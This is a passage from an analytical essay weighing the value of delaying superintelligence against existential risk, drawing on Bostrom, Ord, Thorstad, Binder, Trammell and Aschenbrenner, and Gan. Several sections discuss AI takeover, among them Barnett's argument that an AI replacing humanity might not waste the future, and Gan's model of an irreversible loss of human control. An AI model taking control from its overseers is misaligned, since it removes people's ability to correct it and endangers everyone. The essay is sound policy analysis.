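The argument starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Computers can avoid many erasures, but they need some to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a minimum of roughly 10^-30 degrees, and the same energy will erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today.

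If this is right, Bostrom's count of lives lost per second is misleading, because a civilisation of simulated people would hardly want to run its simulations now. A year's delay would make almost no difference to computing due to begin a trillion years later. The delay would still put galaxies out of reach, because the civilisation would have to spread out and collect its resources before going dormant.

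Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer can use objects that have not yet reached equilibrium instead of releasing its heat into the background radiation. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the two objects were from equilibrium at the start, and waiting for space to cool does not increase it. A civilisation would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to equilibrium.

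This reply seems to remove most of the reason to wait, though Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that its simple model leaves out some features of an expanding universe. Ord adds that hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures. The two sides agree on the value of reaching galaxies early, and Bennett and colleagues argue that a cooling universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

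### Other civilisations

All these estimates assume that nobody else will use the galaxies. In a footnote, Bostrom notes that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will have settled much of it before we could arrive. That is partly why he counted only one supercluster. If others would settle the most distant galaxies, our delay would not leave them unused.

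Competition could also make us lose more from a delay. Suppose we and neighbouring civilisations all spread at nearly the speed of light, and would meet a billion light years from Earth in every direction. If we ignore the expansion of space, starting a year late moves the border half a light year closer to us. We lose about one part in 700 million of our territory, seven or eight times the share in Ord's calculation. But our neighbours gain what we lose, so the total value falls only if they make worse use of it than we would.

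We have seen no sign of such neighbours, but this is weaker evidence against their existence than it seems. Ord shows that if a civilisation spreads at nearly the speed of light, the first light from its expansion reaches us only shortly before its spacecraft do. He also notes that finding life elsewhere might change what people want to do in space. Settlers who had planned to fill a barren universe might instead study or protect the life they found, and leave many reachable galaxies alone.

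## Why astronomical waste favours safety over speed, and who disputes it

In the first half of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concludes that bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost anything else a philanthropist could achieve. In the second half, he argues that people who accept this should work on safety rather than speed.

### From speed to safety

The case for speed assumes that space settlement could support a vast number of people, most of whom would have lives worth living. Bostrom considers the assumption about worthwhile lives modest, because people commonly think that even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation that could settle other galaxies could probably provide decent living conditions. The case also assumes that possible lives count, and that each counts just as much however many other people there are and whenever they live.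 Utilitarians accept this, but so can people who value friendship, noble character or art, as long as the value adds up across people and times.

On these premises, a year's delay is a huge loss in absolute terms, but extinction is a far bigger one because it removes an entire future that could last for billions of years, rather than one year of it.

We can turn this comparison into an exchange rate between delay and risk. Suppose that a successful future would last T years and that each year would be worth about the same. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of the total. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total in expectation. The two are equal when

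d = T / 100

If T is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions of years. Ord calculated that one part in 5 billion of the galaxies is lost each year, which gives 50 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a fifty-millionth of a percentage point.

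The formula slightly understates the case for safety because it assumes that success is otherwise nearly certain. If the chance of success is only 50 percent, the expected loss from a delay is half as large, because half the time there would be no future to shorten. A gain of one percentage point in the chance of success then offsets a delay of about 20 million years if T is a billion years.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants to maximise expected welfare should, in practice, minimise existential risk. His conclusion doesn't show that delaying AI would reduce that risk. If waiting exposed humanity to other catastrophes that superintelligence would have prevented, the same reasoning could favour an early launch.

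### If the danger never ends

The exchange rate depends almost entirely on T, and a civilisation that could last a billion years might still destroy itself within a thousand. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. If that risk never changed, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average. Reducing launch risk by one percentage point would then add ten years of expected future, enough to offset about ten years of delay.

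The table gives the exchange rate for different levels of risk after a successful launch.

| Risk of extinction after launch | Expected length of the future | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a century, forever | about 500 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% a year, forever | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 0.01% a year, forever | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| One in a million a year, forever | 1 million years | 10,000 years |
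| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| None, with galaxies lost at Ord's rate | equivalent to 5 billion years | 50 million years |

The philosopher David Thorstad uses similar arithmetic against people who think that existential risk is both very high and overwhelmingly important to reduce. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, so humanity gains less by surviving the present if the future is more dangerous. The reduction is worth a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20 percent a century, and half a century's value if it is 2 percent.

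The result is much the same if people can reduce the risk by a given fraction rather than a given number of percentage points. Halving a 20 percent risk is then worth as much as halving a 2 percent risk, and even eliminating the risk for one century is worth no more than a century of human life.

Thorstad also considers a future that gets better over time. If settlers spread at a constant speed in all directions, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of each century might too. With a risk of 20 percent a century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times the present century, instead of a tenth of it. This makes safety look much better compared with, say, fighting poverty, but not compared with avoiding delay, because a delay would postpone the growth too. The value lost to a year's delay rises in the same proportion, so one percentage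 point of risk is still worth about five years of delay.

Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. In a related paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) replies that this reduction sounds tiny only because it refers to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, which nobody alive today can arrange.

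For AI, this means that a safer launch is worth billions of years only if later generations also avoid destroying themselves. Other dangers reduce its value too. Thorstad's example is a programme to prevent biological catastrophes, which would save a year of life for about 13 cents on its designers' most favourable estimate. Once he includes a 20 percent risk of extinction each century from all causes, the cost rises to $50, because many of the people counted as saved would die in some other catastrophe or never be born.

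### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.01 percent. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead of two, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the period ended.

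Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, survival is hopeless, and the person should try to enjoy the days that are left.

He doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by a factor of a thousand or more. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 a century, compared with one in six for all causes. A superintelligence that had taken over Earth could easily take over a small colony on Mars too.

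A third reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety, and the risk should eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risks come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a country that learned to deflect asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have little reason to do when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

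In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. This may be reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but it means his criticism does not settle how much a safer launch of superintelligence would be worth, because a successful launch might itself make the future safe.

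*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay replying to Thorstad, argues that applying a constant yearly rate to the risk from superintelligence overstates the chance that it eventually kills everyone. It treats nuclear war as a danger that returns every year, and superintelligence as one that humanity might face only once. If people survive the transition to superintelligence, that risk may be over, and if superintelligence is impossible, the risk never existed.

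The essay also argues that we don't know the true rate. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent a year are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years rather than 1,000, because the lower rate accounts for most of the average. The essay also suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's survival for good. A 5 percent chance of lasting a billion years adds 50 million years to the expected future, and makes one percentage point worth about 500,000 years.

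The 5 percent is admittedly a personal judgement, but the conclusion survives much lower figures. If humanity had only a one in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion years, one percentage point of risk reduction would still be worth about 1,000 years of delay. The rate would fall to a decade only if we were almost certain that humanity will never become safe. Thorstad has shown only that nobody has good evidence that it will. His criticism therefore lowers the exchange rate, perhaps greatly, but is unlikely to bring it down to a few years unless we also give small chances of a very long future less than their full weight.

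### If the end comes sooner or later with progress

The calculations so far assume that a late start leaves less time before the end. Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that whether it does depends on what ends humanity. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value. Advancing all progress by a year moves the whole curve one year to the left.

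If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when the Sun burns out, advancing progress replaces one year at today's level with one extra year at the final level. Let v₀ be the value of a year now and v₁ the value of a year at the end. The gain from advancing progress by a small number of years δ is about

(v₁ − v₀) × δ

But progress may bring the end forward too. Suppose that some future invention always leads to extinction soon after people discover it. If they discover it a year earlier, they also die out a year earlier. They skip a year at today's level and get nothing in exchange, so the total changes by

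−v₀ × δ

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a shorter version of Ord's argument, compares advancing progress to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

A delay reverses the signs. Suppose a year is worth 1 unit now and would be worth 1,000 units in the final period. If the end date is fixed, a one-year delay loses 999 units. If the end moves with progress, the delay gains 1 unit, because humanity gets an extra year like this one and still has everything that would have followed.

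Delay causes the waste Bostrom describes if the date when the future ends is fixed regardless of technological progress, as when galaxies recede and stars burn whatever people on Earth are doing. But if a technological civilisation usually destroys itself a few thousand years after inventing superintelligence, it will never use most of those galaxies, and it would lose almost none of its future by delaying a year. Forethought lists nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy among the endings that progress might bring forward, and asteroids and supervolcanoes among those it would not.

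Uncertainty about the type of ending therefore reduces the expected loss from delay. If the two types are equally likely, the expected loss in the example falls from 999 units to 499. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies twice as much delay as it would if the end date were known to be fixed, provided that the future is equally long in both cases.

Ord's formulas also explain why Bostrom's exchange rate is so high. The value of reducing extinction risk increases with the length of the future, while the value lost to a delay depends only on how good life is at the beginning and at the end. If life keeps improving until the end, the rate is lower than the simple formula gives, because an average year is worth less than the last one. For example, if value grows with the cube of time, an average year is worth a quarter of the final year. In a future of a billion years, reducing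 extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth 2.5 million years of delay instead of 10 million.

Ord wants supporters of progress to consider how humanity might end, which they rarely do, but he doesn't conclude that progress is bad. His result concerns progress of every kind at once, whereas a pause in AI would delay some kinds much more than others. The pause might reduce the danger as well as postpone it if safety research and political institutions kept improving while AI capabilities stood still, but it could increase the danger if it mainly held back defences against other threats.

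### If AI takes humanity's place

Matthew Barnett, whose estimate of the deaths from a ten-year delay appeared earlier, disputes an assumption shared by the previous objections, that an AI catastrophe would destroy the future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave a nearly lifeless planet, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist. It would presumably build a civilisation of its own, which could spread through the galaxies as humans might have done. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people killed but would not cause astronomical waste.

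If this is right, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 82 million deaths in expectation. If advanced AI would eventually prevent all 62 million yearly deaths, reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of at most about 16 months, instead of 10 million years. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one. By the same arithmetic, the one-year delay would allow 62 million deaths and prevent 820 million, while the ten-year delay would allow more than 600 million and prevent 82 million.

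The objection also makes any large benefit from AI relevant again. In most scenarios where AI kills everyone, it uses extremely advanced technology. Barnett argues that the same technology could cure ageing or make goods abundant. One reader replied that it could not do so "just as easily", because curing ageing is a specific goal, while an AI might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal on a large enough scale.

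Some AI catastrophes would leave no successor. For instance, a terrorist might use a fairly weak AI to make a biological weapon. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would soon fail and the computers would stop. Bostrom's argument applies in full to this kind of risk.

Whether a real AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI civilisation would be like. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which includes any AI that people build. A flourishing AI civilisation might therefore not count as a catastrophe. One that filled the galaxies with machinery but had no experiences would count, and Bostrom calls that outcome "a Disneyland without children".

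Barnett thinks the worry about consciousness assumes, without justification, that brains have a special quality that computers cannot reproduce. People who rely on Bostrom's larger estimate of lost lives can hardly disagree with him, because that estimate counts only people simulated on computers. But the worry doesn't need such a strong assumption. Even if computers can support conscious minds, an AI civilisation might have little use for such minds, or its minds might be so unlike ours that we could not tell whether they were happy or in agony.

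In an earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett suggests that consciousness may arise naturally in any sufficiently complex mind. An AI that wants to make paperclips may have a strange goal, but so does a man who wants a luxury watch, and both may get real satisfaction from achieving it. Barnett finds the arguments on both sides inconclusive, and concludes that aligning AI with human wishes may have close to zero value for a utilitarian who counts all minds equally.

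A critic replied that nearly all of the future's value will come from beings who deliberately try to make the universe better, and hardly any will be a by-product of ordinary production and consumption. If so, it matters a great deal whether the beings in charge care about the welfare of others. If an AI killed eight billion people, that would be some evidence that it doesn't care about others' welfare.

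Another reader, Denkenberger, argued that replacement matters little in the long run only if an AI future and a human one are almost equal in value, to within one part in a billion or less. The future is so large that even a small difference between them would outweigh everything that happens this century.

Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover now gives them only a little more time in charge by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control is likely but pointed out that Barnett's answer holds only if that loss is practically certain.

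Suppose the future lasts a billion years, an AI civilisation would be 10 percent less valuable than a human one, and humans who avoid a takeover now have a 10 percent chance of keeping control permanently. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would then justify roughly 100,000 years of delay, a hundredth of Bostrom's figure. If both percentages were 1 instead of 10, it would justify about 1,000 years. It would justify only ten years if the two percentages multiplied to one in a million.

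But Denkenberger's argument has a gap. The two futures will almost certainly differ in value, but the decision depends on the expected difference. If an AI civilisation is as likely to be better than a human one as to be worse, by similar amounts, the expected difference is about zero. If it is likely to be better, the same enormous numbers would favour a takeover. The astronomical argument for safety therefore needs a reason to think that a future under AI control would be worse. The best reasons are that human control keeps people who care about welfare in charge, and that people could still hand over control if they later decided AI would do better, whereas an AI in power would have no need to hand it back. These reasons seem good enough to make the expected difference more than one part in a million, though nobody can say how much more.

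Barnett also objects more generally that our actions have no foreseeable effects on the distant future. Experts cannot predict the effects of housing policy over 30 years, so he sees no credible way to predict what an AI policy will do over billions. Ord's chapter contains the standard reply, that extinction is an exception because it could happen within our lifetimes, people could prevent it, and nobody would recover from it. This reply works well for an asteroid but less well for an AI takeover, because humans may eventually lose control anyway.

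Finally, Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk by much. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. This is a good argument against long pauses in the use of present systems. It is weaker for a system that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to fix the fault. One reader also pointed out that society has a harder time adapting to AI if the technology changes very quickly.

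Some people reject the whole comparison. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* warns that AIs might be able to turn resources into happiness so efficiently that utilitarianism would require us to give them everything. Critics of utilitarianism have long used such imaginary "utility monsters" to argue that the theory is wrong. Anyone who agrees with these critics can still value humanity's survival for its own sake, but they can't use Bostrom's count of lives to show how much it matters, because that count gives human lives no special weight.

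### Discounting, diminishing returns and tiny probabilities

People who discount the future reject the premise that it makes no difference when people live. At a constant yearly discount rate, the whole future is worth one year divided by the rate, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that. At 3 percent a year, the reduction is worth about four months of delay, and at 0.1 percent it is worth ten years. For it to be worth 10 million years, the discount rate must be no more than one part in a billion a year.

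Ord gives several reasons to reject such discounting. Economists have good grounds to discount money, since people can invest it and richer people gain less from it, but these grounds don't apply to welfare itself. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit. Ord accepts that we should allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, but would estimate that chance directly. Thorstad notes that if the risk of extinction is high and lasting, this allowance alone can reduce the weight given to the distant future about as much as impatience does, without any claim that later people matter less.

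One objection is that adding people has diminishing returns, so value does not keep adding up as the population grows. Perhaps the diversity of lives and achievements is part of what matters, and a second galaxy full of people would add less diversity than the first. Bostrom replies that his conclusion holds as long as some significant part of what matters does add up.

Diminishing returns strengthen the case for safety over speed. Suppose that the value of the future grows with the square root of the number of galaxies that people settle. A year of delay that loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies then loses only one part in 10 billion of the value, so one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 100 million years of delay instead of 50 million. This is because delay loses only the last few galaxies, which add the least value, while extinction loses all of them. Diminishing returns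 weaken the argument only when we weigh the distant future against the interests of people alive today, because they make that future less valuable.

Others accept all of Bostrom's claims about value but deny that we should simply multiply value by probability. Thorstad lists proposals to ignore extremely small probabilities however much is at stake, to give extra weight to bad outcomes, or to avoid gambles whose odds nobody knows. He also lists views that limit what we owe to the future for other reasons, for instance that people have a right to pursue their own projects or that duties to repair past injustices come first.

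Distrust of tiny probabilities counts against Bostrom's most extreme conclusion, that even the slightest reduction in risk is worth a delay. A person who ignores chances below one in a million would see no reason to wait ten years for a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point. But they could support a ten-year delay that lowered the risk from 20 to 18 percent, because two percentage points is not a tiny probability. They would have to look more carefully at the assumption that success leads to billions of good years. If the chance of that is itself very small, they would ignore it too, and the exchange rate between delay and risk would fall towards the few years or decades that Thorstad's model gives.

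## Catastrophes that could strike during the wait

Even if reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth millions of years of delay, waiting until superintelligence is almost perfectly safe may not be the best choice, because humanity could die out in the meantime. Countries could fight a nuclear war, someone could release an engineered virus, or existing AI systems could cause a disaster. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, could help governments avoid wars, foresee the results of major decisions and counter new biological weapons. If he is right, delaying it would leave people exposed for longer to dangers it could reduce.

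*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls these dangers state risks, because they come from being in a vulnerable state, and they add up for as long as that state lasts. The launch of superintelligence is a step risk, or transition risk, which comes from a single event and does not grow just because the event happens later. Delay can reduce the step risk by giving safety researchers more time, but it adds state risk and may leave humanity to face other dangerous new technologies without a superintelligence to help.

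### A rule for when to stop waiting

In 2021 Damon Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off. In the model, the only goal is for humanity to survive until advanced AI is launched and for the launch to succeed. A successful launch ends all other existential risk, and a failed one kills everyone.

Let h be the yearly background catastrophe risk, p the current launch risk, and r the continuous rate at which launch risk falls. If humanity launches after t years, the chance of success is

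e^(−h × t) × (1 − p)

where the first part is the chance of surviving the wait. Waiting a little longer reduces launch risk at the rate r × p. It also exposes humanity to background risk at the rate h, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is h × (1 − p). The gain and the cost are equal when

p = h / (h + r)

and humanity should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. Suppose h is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, which makes r about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.94 percent, and the risk takes 29 years to reach it.

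An immediate launch would succeed 80 percent of the time, and a launch after 29 years would succeed 96 percent. Waiting 20 or 40 years instead would lower the chance of success by less than one percentage point. But waiting 223 years would be as bad as launching immediately, and if humanity never launched, it would have about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

With the same launch risks, Bostrom's basic model for people alive today gave a wait of only eight months. His rule has almost the same form, but the loss from each year of waiting is the 2.5 percent of people who die that year, rather than a 0.1 percent chance that everyone dies. This raises the threshold from 0.94 to 18.6 percent. At today's death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during the 29 years, and Binder's model gives those deaths no weight because other people would be born to take their place.

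If safety work stops reducing launch risk, the model oddly implies that humanity should launch even at a 90 percent risk, because a constant background risk makes extinction certain in the end. This holds only if nothing else can bring the background risk close to zero. Better treaties, vaccines and early warning systems might do so, and humanity could then survive without the gamble. Superintelligence might also remove only part of the background risk. If it removed half, and the goal were for humanity to last as long as possible, the optimal wait would increase from 29 to about 36 years.

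The table shows how the wait depends on background risk when launch risk starts at 20 percent.

| Yearly background risk | Launch threshold if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 743 years | 93 years | 17 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 300 years | 51 years | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 0.94% | 79 years | 29 years | 7 years |
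| 1% | 8.7% | none | 8 years | 4 years |

If launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, a tenfold cut in background risk adds about 22 years to the wait, except when background risk is already high. A rough estimate of background risk is therefore enough to conclude that the wait should last decades rather than months or millennia, but choosing between 30 years and 70 requires a precise one.

A government may face more risk than humanity does, since a nuclear war could destroy its country without killing everyone. If it puts that danger at 1 percent a year and cares only about its own survival, it will launch advanced AI at a risk of 8.7 percent. Binder noticed that a new safety technique that lowers the risk of launching may lead such a government to launch sooner, at a risk still far too high for everyone else.

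### How likely the other catastrophes are

Natural dangers add very little to the risk of catastrophe during the wait. The top row of the table gives an upper limit on the yearly risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes, as cited in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The limit is based on the long record of natural catastrophes and on how long mammal species usually last.

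There is no such record for dangers that people create. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in a tournament to estimate the risks from these dangers. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions. The median superforecaster estimated a 0.074 percent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median among 13 nuclear experts was 0.55 percent. Published estimates of similar outcomes range from 0.005 to 1.58 percent, a factor of about 300.

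Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens differ just as widely. Hadshar and the institute compare the superforecasters' 0.01 percent by 2100 with Ord's 3.3 percent by 2120. The figures differ partly because Ord counts any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Adding the nuclear and pathogen figures and spreading them evenly over the years gives a background risk of about 0.001 percent a year for the superforecasters and about 0.035 percent for Ord. Both are well below the 0.1 percent a year that economists often take from the Stern Review. In Binder's model, if launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, these background risks justify waits of 72 and 39 years respectively.

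All these numbers rest on weak evidence. Nuclear weapons have never caused a catastrophe on the scale the tournament asked about, so most forecasters started from a base rate of zero and disagreed about how to adjust it. One team found that different ways of counting past events changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters relied on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each one came to war, and governments may have kept others secret. Forecasts of extinction also depend on models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and nobody has been able to test those models.

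The pathogen estimates came from a separate survey after the tournament, without the debate and revision that went into the nuclear ones. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over 80 years. The forecasters also estimated the risk they expected overall, which might account for the chance that superintelligence prevents a war in 2070. Binder's model requires the risk in a world where superintelligence is still delayed.

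Existing and near-future AI adds a risk that is even harder to estimate. The tournament's forecasts of extinction caused by AI do not separate the launch of superintelligence from the use of weaker systems. Bostrom worries that weaker systems could control huge swarms of armed drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war.

Binder's model counts only catastrophes that end humanity's future. The superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, more than 50 times the chance they gave near-extinction. Humanity would probably recover from such a war, but the survivors might have weaker institutions and less trust between countries when they launched superintelligence. This is another reason not to wait too long, though nobody knows how much weight it deserves.

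### Whether faster progress is safer

The calculations so far treat background risk as constant, but technology can raise or lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

In the simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity needs 100 years of progress at today's speed to reach a safe level, and the risk is 0.1 percent a year until then. The total risk is about 10 percent. At twice the speed, humanity spends half as long at each dangerous level, and the total is about 5 percent. If progress stops before the safe level, the yearly risk never goes away and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If no level of technology is safe, catastrophe is also certain, so faster progress cannot make it more likely.

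This does not show that a safe level exists, but the second part of the argument gives a reason to expect one. It builds on Aschenbrenner's earlier model, which Thorstad criticised, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer. The yearly risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the new model, technology itself creates the danger, which answers one of Thorstad's objections. Long-term survival is possible only if γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value, is above 1, and most estimates suggest it is.

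In a simulation with a γ of 1.5, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same figures, freezing all technology for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points.

These effects are small compared with plausible changes in launch risk. The freeze would do as much good as harm if it cut launch risk by about one percentage point. In the earlier example, launch risk falls by two points in the first year alone. So even if faster progress is generally safer, a pause can be worthwhile when it makes a dangerous launch much safer.

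The argument is weakest when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. If scientists will carry out 100 experiments, each with a 0.1 percent chance of ending the world, doing them in half the time leaves the total risk the same, and doing none of them is safest. If experiments are more dangerous when they happen at the same time, speed increases the risk. Good policy can offset this, because one safety measure may protect against many experiments, as when officials monitor wastewater for new diseases. But other measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to measures that protect against many experiments. Launching superintelligence resembles a dangerous experiment at least as much as it resembles living with a dangerous technology.

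Faster progress can also be harmful if safety improves with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. In one example of this, speeding up technology enough makes catastrophe certain, while slower progress would have given humanity a chance of avoiding it. AI safety may be like this if researchers need years to learn from each result before they can plan the next experiment.

The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Getting vaccines sooner and tools for engineering viruses later would be better than speeding up both. A pause limited to AI is also selective, so its effect depends on which defences it delays. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes their imagined society safer. They assume this regulation is close to ideal. Growiec and Prettner add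 that it may never come if AI takes over decisions about regulation with values that were fixed before anyone noticed that growth was dangerous.

In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader suggested that stopping growth would cut the yearly risk almost to zero, because nobody would invent new dangers. One reply is that most of today's risk probably comes from existing dangers, such as nuclear stockpiles, that would remain. This is plausible for nuclear war but less so for engineered pathogens, where most of the danger may come from methods that nobody has developed yet.

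In a new version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, treats this as proof that pausing only prolongs the danger. But it quotes a passage saying that permanent stagnation can reduce transition risk and faster growth can increase it.

### A pause during the last 18 months

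In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the distinction between state and step risk to a leading AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe at issue is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Half of the danger is state risk, which builds up every month that a model is in use. The other half is step risk, which comes with each move to a more capable model, however quickly the company makes it.

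The numbers follow an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75 percent, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Safety research normally gets 5 percent of the computing power, and a month of this research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

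Gan measures the value of a month's pause as

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge the month adds, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start A is large and w is tiny, so a one-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Near the end, the current model is already very dangerous and there is little danger left for new knowledge to prevent. Earlier months of pause are therefore worth more, and late ones do harm.

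This benchmark assumes that the company follows the same path after the pause as it would have followed without one. The results depend heavily on what the company does with its computing power during the pause.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start | When a further pause starts to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| All for customers | 57% | month 14.8 |
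| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 40% | month 15.9 |
| Capability research moves to safety | 15% | month 16.7 |

Gan assumed the 40 percent in order to set how productive safety research is. Moving the capability researchers' computing power to safety multiplies safety's share by 11 but only about doubles the rate of learning, because of diminishing returns. That still reduces the remaining risk from 40 to 15 percent. But it extends the period in which a pause helps by less than a month, since even fast learning cannot offset the risk of keeping a very dangerous model in use. A company that could shut down its newest model during the pause would have less reason to avoid a late pause.

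Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that restricts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, which stretches the 18 months to 30. The company then spends longer with each dangerous model, and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start instead lowers that chance by 4.7 points, even if researchers learn nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later gets through the most dangerous stages faster. But this benefit disappears if rapid jumps in capability are more dangerous than gradual ones, as critics of pauses fear.

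Gan mainly asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the example, each stage can come at most 12 months late, and total risk is limited to about 5 percent a month. Without safety work, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Spending a year entirely on safety and then following the original development path works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

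Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the 75 percent is a judgement many people would consider too high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe. The paper shows how the timing of a pause depends on the model's assumptions, but the dates are not forecasts.

### Pausing early or late

Bostrom advises hurrying until a system is ready and pausing just before deploying it, which seems to contradict Gan's result. One reason for the difference is that in Bostrom's model the AI itself can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so developers can study a finished system before it poses any danger. In Gan's model, half of the danger comes from models in use, and the steps towards a finished system are dangerous too, so most of the damage may have happened by the time it is ready.

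Gan and Bostrom also disagree about how fast researchers learn. Gan uses a rate of 8.3 percent a month from the start, or about 64 percent a year. Bostrom assumes only 5 or 10 percent a year before the burst of progress he expects from studying a finished system. If early safety work is as slow as Bostrom thinks, an early pause achieves much less.

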